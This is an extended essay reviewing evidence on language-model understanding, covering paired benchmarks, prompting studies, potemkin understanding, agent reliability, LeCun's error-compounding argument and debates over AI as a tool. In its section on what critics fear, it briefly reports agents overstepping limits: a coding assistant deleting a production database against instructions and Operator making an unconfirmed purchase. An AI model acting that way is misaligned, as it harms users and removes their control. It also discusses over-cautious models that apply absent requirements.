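A model that always answers "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so S = 0, although it would get full marks on a test of only questions like the original. A model that always answers "walk" also scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the required action every time it was necessary, but also 18 per cent of the time when it was not, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The table gives the published values of S, which Li and colleagues calculated from unrounded figures.

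| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Always "drive" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

All ten models in the test applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. Ordinary scoring, which counts only p_A, therefore made them all look better than they were. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first under ordinary scoring but fourth on selectivity.

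The human figure is optimistic because the ratings used to calculate it were also used to choose which pairs stayed in the test. This makes DeepSeek V4 Pro's result more impressive, but its lead over the raters is too small to show that it outperforms people. The result does show that a language model can take hidden requirements into account about as selectively as people do, at least on short questions with two possible answers.

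Selectivity counts two very different mistakes equally. Walking to the car wash defeats the purpose of the trip, whereas driving 50 metres for a gift card only wastes some fuel. A model with a high p_R may understand the situation but be too cautious. GPT-5.4 was still making the more serious mistake in July 2026, when Li and colleagues collected their results. On questions where an object had to be at the destination, it chose the right action only 47 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did.

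The same caution applies to the people or programs that mark the answers. When Li and colleagues told a grading model about the hidden requirement, it applied the requirement to the edited versions too, and marked 95 of 96 correct answers to them as wrong.

Right answers can therefore mislead as much as wrong ones, and for the same reason. A right answer is strong evidence of understanding only if a system without understanding would rarely give it. For example, a model that always says "drive" will answer the car wash question correctly every time.

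### What a better prompt reveals

If a model has knowledge that it fails to use, a better prompt may bring it out. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the independent researcher Heejin Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Given only the question, the model recommended walking in all 20 runs. When Jo told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, it recommended driving, the right answer, in 17 of 20 runs. When Jo instead gave it facts about the user's car, such as that it was parked in the driveway, it answered correctly in only 6 of 20.

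The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Jo's instructions didn't mention cars, so the model must have supplied the connection between the car and the car wash. This is good evidence that it had the relevant knowledge even when it answered wrongly.

A follow-up question gives weaker evidence. When the model recommended walking, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" In the runs without special instructions, the model corrected itself 95 per cent of the time. But the question practically contains the answer, and Jo acknowledges that it is leading.

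Wu and colleagues had a better way to check for unused knowledge. They took cases in which four models had noticed that a request was impossible but complied anyway, and asked about the relevant fact without the original task. Each model gave a sound answer in more than 90 per cent of cases. However, the result doesn't cover the many requests where the models hadn't noticed a problem.

Knowledge that a prompt brings out can disappear again when the prompt changes. A second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), gave the same four-step instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 runs. Jo then placed the instructions inside an interview coaching program's prompt of more than 60 lines. The model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

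Jo argues that the long prompt made the model answer before it had reasoned, because it included advice such as "lead with specifics". In one response from a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. This fits the explanation, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, so the study doesn't isolate the cause. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so it's unclear how much of its perfect score was due to the four steps.

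Neither study included a version of the question in which walking was the right answer, so a prompt that made a model answer "drive" more often may have improved its reasoning or only made it more cautious. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models with their pairs, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by just 0.04. One of the three prompts, an instruction to list the conditions for reaching the goal, had seemed to work on the 500-prompt test, where it raised the share of test prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten tries from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent.

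A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most important resource or place in the question was missing. DeepSeek R1 still found real requirements as well as before, but its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 because it now also applied requirements that weren't there.

These results are less of a problem for Jo's first study than they may seem. Three of the four models were already right more than 90 per cent of the time when the requirement applied, so a prompt could not help them much there. The test also required models to put their answer on the first line, which would weaken any prompt that asks for reasoning if Jo's explanation is correct. But we can't take the rise from 0 to 85 per cent as a measure of better reasoning until someone runs Jo's instructions on paired questions.

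Whether the prompting studies show understanding depends on what understanding requires. Sonnet 4.5 knew that a car has to be at the car wash, but the studies don't show that it could work out which unstated facts matter without being told to look for them, because the prompt helped it do this. In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a closely related difficulty for AI, the frame problem. A critic can reasonably say that understanding a situation includes knowing what matters in it. A student who solves a problem only after the teacher says "First write down what you are trying to achieve" knows the facts but still has something to learn.

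### Potemkin understanding

The same doubt about right answers applies to whole exams, because an exam tests only a tiny fraction of what someone can do with a concept. Teachers still trust exams, and Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

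They express this formally. An interpretation f of a concept sorts every relevant example x into valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set K is a minimal set of examples for which the following holds:

if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in K, then f = f*

A person who gets everything in K right must therefore have the correct interpretation. But a model may interpret a concept in a way that no person would. It could define a haiku correctly and then accept a poem with nine syllables in the middle line as one. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

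Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, also question the assumption that researchers should evaluate models on tests made for people. The point applies to low scores as well as high ones. A person who fails an easy question will probably fail harder ones on the same subject, because human mistakes follow known patterns. If models' mistakes don't follow those patterns, we can't make the same prediction about a model. Critics who use Mancoridis and colleagues' argument to dismiss good exam results therefore weaken their own inference from a model's failure on an easy question.

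To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the Shakespearean sonnet and the sunk cost fallacy. They used definitions as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then gave each model three kinds of task with the concepts it had defined correctly:

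- **Judging whether an example fits the concept.** The average failure score was 0.55. This scale runs from 0 for perfect answers to 1 for guessing, so about 28 per cent of the answers were wrong.
- **Producing an example.** The models failed 40 per cent of the time.
- **Editing an example so that it fits or no longer fits.** Here, too, they failed 40 per cent of the time.

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised this when asked.

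The models might have had a consistent but slightly wrong idea of each concept. To test this, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge whether it was an example. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its first answer in about a third of cases, compared with fewer than 2 per cent for the reasoning model o3-mini.

Another test started from exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them and later graded its own answers. Sometimes it had to write a slightly wrong answer on purpose, so that it couldn't do well by approving everything. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an unexpected grade means the model has made a mistake somewhere. They also argue that the rate of unexpected grades gives a lower limit for its misunderstandings, since it may also approve answers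 that it doesn't realise are wrong. On average, about 31 per cent of the grades were unexpected, or 0.62 on the scale where 1 is guessing.

In one case, Claude had to name the relationship between two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", then rejected that answer. Either Claude's idea of a third cousin was incoherent or it miscounted the generations, as people often do.

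The most serious weakness is the lack of a human comparison. Definitions are a keystone only if people who can define a concept can also use it, but many students can define the sunk cost fallacy without recognising it in a story. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they report no test of people on the same tasks in the main part of their paper. If people also failed many of these tasks, definitions would be a poor test of understanding in people as well as models.

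Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a correct definition alone is too little evidence of understanding. They repeated part of the analysis with a stricter keystone, which also required a model to judge several examples correctly, and found that this improved the results only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered all ten further questions correctly. A model with a 95 per cent chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time.

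The two tests of consistency also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second worst at recognising its own examples but best at agreeing with its own answers to exam-style questions. Gemini 2.0 was among the best on the first test and the worst on the second. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, we would expect the rankings to be more similar. Some of the literary tasks may also depend on spelling and sound, which models can't read directly from tokens.

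The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was somewhat better than DeepSeek-V3 at judging examples but worse at editing them, so extra reasoning did not clearly fix the problem. The study gives good reason not to treat a correct definition as proof that a model can use a concept. But a model that judges 72 per cent of examples correctly, where guessing would give 50, has evidently learned part of the concept, so it doesn't follow that the understanding is an illusion.

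### Which error patterns would be strong evidence

An error is most informative when it persists despite changes that should have removed it, as Nim's failure to learn grammar did. How much an error shows about understanding also depends on whether we take understanding to mean reliable behaviour, the right internal organisation or conscious grasp.

| Error pattern | What it is evidence against |
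|---|---|
| One wrong answer to one wording | Very little |
| Wrong answers that persist across wordings, instructions and tools | Understanding as behaviour, on that subject |
| Answers that stay the same when the relevant fact changes | Understanding as behaviour, even if most of the answers are right |
| Conflicting answers about one concept, too frequent to be slips | Understanding as internal organisation |

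On the behavioural notion, a selectivity near zero would be strong evidence that a model does not understand, because its answers would not depend on the requirement. None of the ten models in CORE-100 came close to zero. The weaker ones had an incomplete grasp of when a requirement matters, and their grasp was poorest for objects that have to be at the destination.

Errors are less direct evidence about internal organisation. A model would answer "walk" whether it had no representation of where the car is or had one that didn't affect its advice. Prompts can help distinguish these cases. If a model represents the situation coherently but tends to answer too quickly, instructions to reason first should help with many kinds of requirement at once, without leading it to add requirements that don't exist. If it relies on local rules, the same instructions should help with some requirements and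 not others. Researchers could test this more directly by changing the internal state that represents the car's location, if they can find one, and seeing whether the advice changes. Li and colleagues suggest such experiments on their pairs as a next step.

If understanding means consciously grasping meaning, errors are weak evidence against it, whatever their pattern. Searle's man in the room never gives a bad answer, but he doesn't know what the Chinese symbols mean. People who answer "two" to the question about Moses get it wrong even though they are fully conscious of what the words mean.

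## The conclusion that language models are limited tools

Critics who call language models limited tools may mean that a model has no goals of its own, that it only recombines what people have written, that it is too unreliable to work unsupervised, or that its method can never lead to human-level intelligence. A system can be limited in one of these ways but not in others. A calculator, for example, has no goals but is very reliable. The four claims also depend on different parts of the critique.

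| Meaning of "limited tool" | Earlier claim it depends on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It has no goals of its own | Models have no body, nothing at stake and no intentions | A model that kept pursuing an aim nobody had given it |
| It recombines what people have written | Models learn from text without contact with the world | Discoveries that go beyond what existing writing contained |
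| It is too unreliable to work unsupervised | Models make characteristic errors | Long unsupervised work with few serious failures |
| Its method cannot reach human-level intelligence | Text carries too little information, and errors accumulate | A model built by the same method that matches people in general |

The claim that language models are unreliable does not depend on a theory of understanding. An employer can count how often a system fails without asking whether it understands the task.

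### Models as cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the best-developed case that models recombine human writing and have no goals, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare models to writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price sums up a great deal about how people make and use a product, so a buyer can act on it without knowing the details. A language model similarly compresses an enormous body of text into something people can use. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

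Agents, by contrast, perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues say large models do not do this, and that more data and computing power "won't change this". They see no reason in principle why another artificial system could not do it one day, since human brains do.

In a later essay, *Large language models are cultural technologies*, Farrell (2025) explains why he expects models to pass on knowledge more than they discover it. People learn what causes what by trying things out, while models learn without that feedback from physical reality. Children are better than models at finding new causal relationships.

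The view had changed little by May 2026. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi still call it a "category error" to see models as self-motivated agents in the making. They also argue, on statistical grounds, that training a model to do well on average sacrifices performance in rare situations to improve it in common ones, so models should do worst on anything really new. GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers fits this prediction.

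However, the word "recombines" is vague. Every proof combines axioms and earlier results, so a model could do nothing but recombine and still settle an open problem. GPT-5.2 seems to have done this with Erdős Problem 728. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more striking case, though it is unclear how much of it was Claude's work. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. If recombination can achieve this much, a system that only recombines isn't necessarily very limited.

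The argument is stronger for questions that only observation can answer. Rearranging existing documents will not reveal the side effects of a new drug. But mathematicians can make discoveries without observing the world, and a program can check them. Models that learn from these checks get feedback that no human wrote, which the comparison with a library leaves out.

The lack of goals is also less limiting than it sounds. It may keep a system from starting anything by itself, but an agent can take hundreds of steps toward a goal its user supplies.

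Bender and Hanna draw a harsher conclusion in *The AI Con*. Farrell and colleagues think models could matter as much as print did, but Bender and Hanna mainly see products that companies oversell. They describe chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text, and "AI" as a marketing label for a collection of unrelated technologies. They want buyers to ask what a product automates, how it has been tested, and who gains or loses from its use. These are good questions about any product, but a product can work even if its model handles form without meaning, as Bender and Koller accepted for machine translation.

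### Reliability without supervision

Marcus's case depends mainly on the models' unreliability. He has argued for decades that neural networks generalise poorly on their own, and that developers should combine them with programs that use explicit symbols and rules. If an agent wrongly cancels one booking in ten, an airline can't let it serve customers unsupervised, whether or not it understands what a booking is.

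Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 assistant tasks involving web browsing and file handling, and on 26 simulated airline customer-service cases. Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail a fifth of the time.

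Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another try. They coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently. Newer models were better at judging how often they were right overall, but on the assistant tasks they were no better at telling their successes from their failures.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers, illustrates the problem with an agent that is 70 per cent accurate in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote he gave in July. The agent may solve the same 70 per cent of tasks every time, and then a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on every task. Rabanser and colleagues tell these cases apart with a consistency score,

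C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The predictable agent scores 1 and the unpredictable one 0.16.

Narayanan says that accuracy rose dramatically over the two years while overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. But consistency can fall when a model improves. An agent that fails every task every time has a consistency of 1, while one that solves those tasks nine times out of ten has a consistency of 0.64, although any user would prefer the second. The small gain in reliability therefore means that new models' remaining failures are still hard to foresee, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised. It doesn't mean that new models fail nearly as often as old ones. The results also come from only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each.

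The reliability an agent needs depends on its job. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work. Narayanan thinks that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and working without supervision.

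Marcus's proposed remedy has some support. In Koplow and colleagues' test, running code let models solve long problems that they nearly always failed without it. This is also a reason not to judge a product by the errors its model makes without such tools.

### LeCun's argument from accumulating errors

LeCun argues that unreliability is built into the method. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce each token on the basis of the ones before it. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers for good. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

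P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about once in 23,000 tries. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at this rate, and about every 700 tokens if e is 0.1 per cent.

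In posts reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training on human ratings may postpone the collapse by lowering e, but that the exponential decline remains. He argued that only a fluent model that was not autoregressive would solve the problem. In slides for a New York University seminar, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he also wrote that language models "are not controllable."

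The same formula, applied to moves instead of tokens, roughly fits the models' collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. But an error rate of 1 per cent per token cannot be typical, because a model with that rate would get a 700-token page right less than once in a thousand tries.

Miranda points out that the formula assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery from them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

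Whether a model's errors are independent makes a great difference to how often it completes long tasks. Suppose a model misreads the task in one run out of ten and then gets 10 per cent of its steps wrong. In the other nine runs it understands the task and makes no mistakes. Its average error rate is 1 per cent per step, but it completes 1,000 steps correctly 90 per cent of the time. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) likewise makes the decline in reliability with length depend on how strongly the tokens of an answer are correlated. The paper also argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how much the available context reveals. Such a ceiling would presumably also apply to a person with the same information.

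The assumption that errors are permanent is weaker still. A comment on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the point that a model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning, notice the mistake and correct it. The probability of error then goes up and comes down again. Miranda suggests describing this as a system that moves between two states, on track and off track. If it goes off track with probability e at each step and gets back with probability r, the chance that it is on track after n steps is

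r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

As n grows, this approaches r/(e + r) instead of zero. Voting on each step also removes errors, and it kept the million-step Tower of Hanoi solution free of mistakes. The table compares LeCun's formula with recovery and with a majority vote of three, for e at 1 per cent and r at 10 per cent.

| Steps | No correction | Recovery | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
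| 10 | 90% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% | 74% |

The majority vote works this well only if the three attempts at a step fail independently. No number of votes will remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Random errors are the easiest to remove, and these are the errors that LeCun's formula describes.

The recovery rate in the table is invented, and real rates may be much lower. Small models can continue after an illegal move without detecting it, as Qwen3-4B did. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits models that work with a checker, but reports no results yet. Still, the 17 million lines of Lean are hard to explain if errors are permanent, because no system could write that much without an error. A checker can reject a faulty line and let the model try again.

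So the argument succeeds for a model that writes a long answer in one go without checking it. A person who wrote a long proof without rereading it would have the same problem. The argument also has some force when an agent's steps are irreversible, because noticing a mistaken payment does not bring the money back. But it does not show that autoregressive models are a dead end, since the model's own reasoning or a program around it can correct errors.

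LeCun's other reason, that text is too limited a source, does not depend on the formula. The Decoder reports that in a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, LeCun accepted that language models are useful tools with superhuman knowledge in text form, but denied that they understand physical reality. Brown replied that evolution produced very complex creatures from a rule as simple as leaving more offspring. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks predicting tokens is too simple a task to produce intelligence, but it doesn't show that text contains what a system needs to learn about the physical world.

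### Normal technology, now and later

A measured failure rate is enough to justify supervising a current system. A critic who says that later systems will have the same limit must also explain why the limit will last. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor give an explanation that has little to do with what models can learn.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use the title of *AI as Normal Technology* to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026).

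They expect large effects to take decades because organisations change slowly. In his keynote, Narayanan described how factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The owners took 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever they needed it, and to rearrange their factories around the assembly line. Few other critics would agree, as he did in one sense, that artificial general intelligence is already here. His reason was that today's models could transform the economy once people remove the obstacles to using them.

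Events so far are consistent with slow adoption. In Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, a columnist contrasts the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in 2026 with a bank that still has no chatbot able to sort out a funds transfer. But the columnist also mentions an Anthropic venture that sends engineers into companies outside the technology industry, and expects some banks to have far better chatbots soon.

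Narayanan has become more cautious about ruling out one exception to the pattern of slow change, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a 2025 conversation that O'Reilly reported, he did not expect it to break the pattern. In July 2026 he said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. This is a significant concession, because we can learn little from the history of electricity about a technology that improves itself.

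He still doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Clinical trials, for instance, often take 10 to 15 years, no matter how clever the system that designed the drug is. He also expects self-improvement to work best where a program can verify the result, as with a model's speed, and much less well for creativity, which nobody knows how to test. He describes his ideas about creativity as hypotheses that need checking.

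His prediction could also turn out wrong in ordinary ways. According to a contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. He and Kapoor apply a similar standard to their supporters. Interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. They called this strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, because a single product is little evidence about the long run. By the same reasoning, a model's failure this year is weak evidence that its successors will fail.

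The prescription is harder to test. Narayanan thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be dystopian, even if the systems had good aims. If so, whether AI remains a tool depends partly on what people decide, so the claim that it will remain one can't be a reason for confidence that people will choose to keep it one.

### What the critics fear

Critics who think models are limited disagree about how dangerous the models are. Farrell and colleagues think the story of superintelligent agents distracts people from questions about power. Farrell and Shalizi give an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where a grading system let merchants trade grain without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners mixed good grain with bad until the mixture just qualified for the better grade, at the farmers' expense. Models that summarise people for a bank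 or a government could benefit some people and harm others in the same way.

Overrating the technology can also do harm. After Donald Trump's second election victory, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE, the project to cut the US government, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026.

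Bender and Hanna regard warnings of doom as another form of hype, because such warnings also exaggerate what the machines can do. They worry more about employers who use chatbots as an excuse to make jobs worse, and about public services that replace people with software. LeCun also rejects fears of catastrophe. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* describes him as the only one of AI's three "godfathers" who does not acknowledge the risks of advanced AI. His belief that language models are a dead end is not enough to support his position, because he expects other machines to reach human-level intelligence. His position also depends on his belief that engineers can make those machines controllable.

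Marcus considers the models' unreliability a danger in itself. In 2023 he told the US Senate that AI systems should pass a safety review before wide release, much as medicines do. Rabanser and colleagues list the kind of failures that concern him. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Systems like these can cause harm without having goals of their own or human-level intelligence, if people trust them with important tasks.

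Deliberate misuse is a harder problem for anyone who finds the models' limits reassuring. An airline needs an agent to succeed nearly every time, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt to break into a computer system works 1 per cent of the time, and the attempts are independent, 100 of them succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With the same numbers, LeCun's formula gives a 100-step task only a 37 per cent chance of success. A system can therefore be too unreliable for most businesses and still be useful to a criminal, as long as failed attempts have only minor consequences.

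Narayanan and Kapoor address a version of this worry in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They reply to a critic who agrees that the economic effects have been normal so far, but who wants governments to restrict which models companies may release because he fears cyberattacks and biological weapons. They recommend resilience instead, meaning defences that limit the damage whatever tools an attacker has. Resilience may work well for software that its owners can repair quickly, but it is less reassuring where a single successful attack could do lasting harm. The argument for restrictions there doesn't depend on whether the model understands anything or has goals of its own.

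## The objection from what the models can do

The objection from capabilities is that what a language model can do has the same effects whether or not the model understands. For example, a criminal who uses a model's code to break into a hospital's computers does the same damage even if the model didn't understand the code.

1. A system's effects depend on what it can do, whatever we call its inner state.
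2. When a system succeeds at problems that are new to it, it has an ability, and its failures at other problems don't cancel that ability.
3. Many of the failures that critics pointed out have disappeared in later models.
4. So the failures of current models give little reassurance about what these models or their successors will do.

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the first premise by imagining a future model that kills everyone on Earth. Millennia later, alien archaeologists discover that its training data covered the conquests of Alexander the Great and Caesar. They conclude that it was only matching patterns and never showed true intelligence. The aliens may be right, but the model still killed everyone.

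Critics can accept this and still care about a model's inner state, because knowing it helps predict what the model will do in untested situations. The taxi model, for example, gave nearly perfect directions until researchers forced it to take detours.

Chess illustrates the second premise. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat a grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring and prefer to write poetry. Deep Blue couldn't even play draughts, as Alexander notes, yet it defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A failure at the same kind of task does count against an ability, because it lowers the success rate.

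Errors can also be a danger in themselves. If people let a system take n actions, each with a probability e of a serious mistake that costs d, the expected damage is

n × e × d

Suppose a new model makes half as many mistakes per action as the old one, so its users trust it with ten times as many actions. The expected damage is then five times as high. A critic's list of errors may be a good reason not to trust a model, but it shouldn't reassure us if people already trust that model.

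### Underclaiming

Researchers sometimes make the best current systems seem less capable than they are. Bowman (2021) called this habit "underclaiming" in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* and described several forms of it in research on language processing.

Some papers cite the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting text to the passages in a reading test. People could still answer the questions, but the score of the best model they studied fell from 81 out of 100 to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, making about half as many errors. Yet in 2020, an award-winning paper by Tal Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

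This delay often arises because careful analysis of a model takes time. Bowman picked ten papers at random from the analyses of pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96 per cent right. Researchers could have analysed DeBERTa with much the same methods. Readers of the literature will therefore tend to compare the successes of new models with the weaknesses of old ones. Ten papers are a small sample, and papers at a conference later that year had a median lag of two years rather than nearly three.

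Another form of underclaiming is to cite the octopus paper for more than it shows. Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's argument if "meaning" is a relation between language and something outside it. But on that definition, a translation program that learned only from text works without meaning, even if it built a detailed internal model of the world from that text and uses it for every sentence. So we can't predict from the argument how well the program translates. Some researchers have cited the paper as a finding that particular models do well on tests only by exploiting biased patterns. Others cited it to motivate a new training technique, but their improved model still learned from form alone, so the technique could not help if Bender and Koller are right.

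The third form concerns tests that researchers build from a model's failures. People write questions while a model answers them, and keep only the ones the model gets wrong. Even if the model answers 98 per cent of all questions correctly, it will score zero on this test, and similar models will do badly too. A careful person could also score zero on a test built this way, since people disagree about many questions of language and every answer outside the majority counts as a mistake. Bowman criticises *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* for citing results on a related kind of test, filtered using weak models, as evidence that no language understanding takes place.

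He describes two harms, the first to people whom current systems already treat unfairly. Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications and is pleased with the candidates it finds. If researchers tell the company that the model doesn't understand language, its managers will see no reason to believe them, and will be less likely to listen when the same researchers warn, correctly, that the model is biased against some applicants.

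The second harm is that people fail to prepare. Bowman expected further progress to disrupt education, medicine and law, and to make mass surveillance more effective. He also took seriously the possibility that much more capable systems could cause a catastrophe, though he found none of the arguments for this conclusive. Even if these fears are mistaken, accurate reporting is useful because it could prevent needless spending and regulation.

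He proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should make clear

- what kind of model failed;
- whether it is much less capable than the best current ones;
- whether the researchers designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

Many of the errors described earlier look different given these details. For instance, GPT-4, a 2023 model, had trouble with rare ciphers, but McCoy and colleagues chose those tasks because they expected it to struggle with them.

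Bowman deliberately asks for this information only about failures. He argues that developers usually check that a new model can still do what the old one did, but nobody makes sure that it still fails where the old one failed. This is a fair reason to treat old failures with more suspicion than old successes. But reports of success should still state their conditions, such as who ran the test and what other software the model used. Bowman also considers hype a serious problem, and cites as an example a 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity.

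### Alexander and Marcus on whether scale fixes errors

Bowman's complaint about outdated failures came up again in June 2022, when Alexander's *My Bet* retested prompts that Gary Marcus had used to show the weaknesses of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In one prompt, two trophies are put on a table and another is added, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, a newer version of GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had also published prompts that the first GPT-3 failed. In one, somebody drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The newer version scored 4.5 out of six on these.

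Alexander thought some of the remaining errors were reasonable continuations. Given "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", the model wrote "Spanish". Americans seldom tell each other in English that they speak English, so another language is a reasonable prediction for a system trained to continue text. When he changed the prompt to call for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model wrote "English".

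In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to answer correctly, but denied that the underlying problem, a lack of models of the world, had changed. He said the old examples might work, but new ones of the same types still failed. For example, Davis had just asked GPT-3 when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and told it to think step by step. GPT-3 allowed a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow, and answered nine months.

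Marcus also passed on Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only prompts the old model got wrong, so he could not see whether the new model had become worse at others. When Davis ran the full set of questions, he found a much smaller improvement and some backsliding.

A test built from a model's failures has a serious flaw: it makes that model look worse than it is and its successor look like a bigger advance. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly, it will fail about ten. If we ask it those ten again, it will get about five right and appear to have improved from 0 to 50 per cent, although it has not changed.

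Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning in GPT-4 within a day, if it was basically a larger version of the same design and OpenAI gave them unrestricted access. OpenAI had never given them proper access to GPT-3, and they had tested about 150 examples through somebody else's account. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Failures are easy to find even in a good model. If a model gets about 97 per cent of easy prompts right, as the best ones did in Kelly and colleagues' test, a tester who tries 1,000 will find about 30 failures.

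They disagreed mainly about what the failures showed. Alexander pointed out that GPT-3 had roughly 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 and reasoned noticeably better. He gave an estimate, which he called irresponsible, that the brain has the equivalent of 1,000 times as many weights as GPT-3. He couldn't see how Marcus could infer from this that larger networks would not reach human-level reasoning. A five-year-old he tested on Marcus's questions got 73 per cent right, while GPT-3 got 63 per cent. He suspected that people also build their models of the world out of patterns, though he put the chance that he was right at close to 50 per cent.

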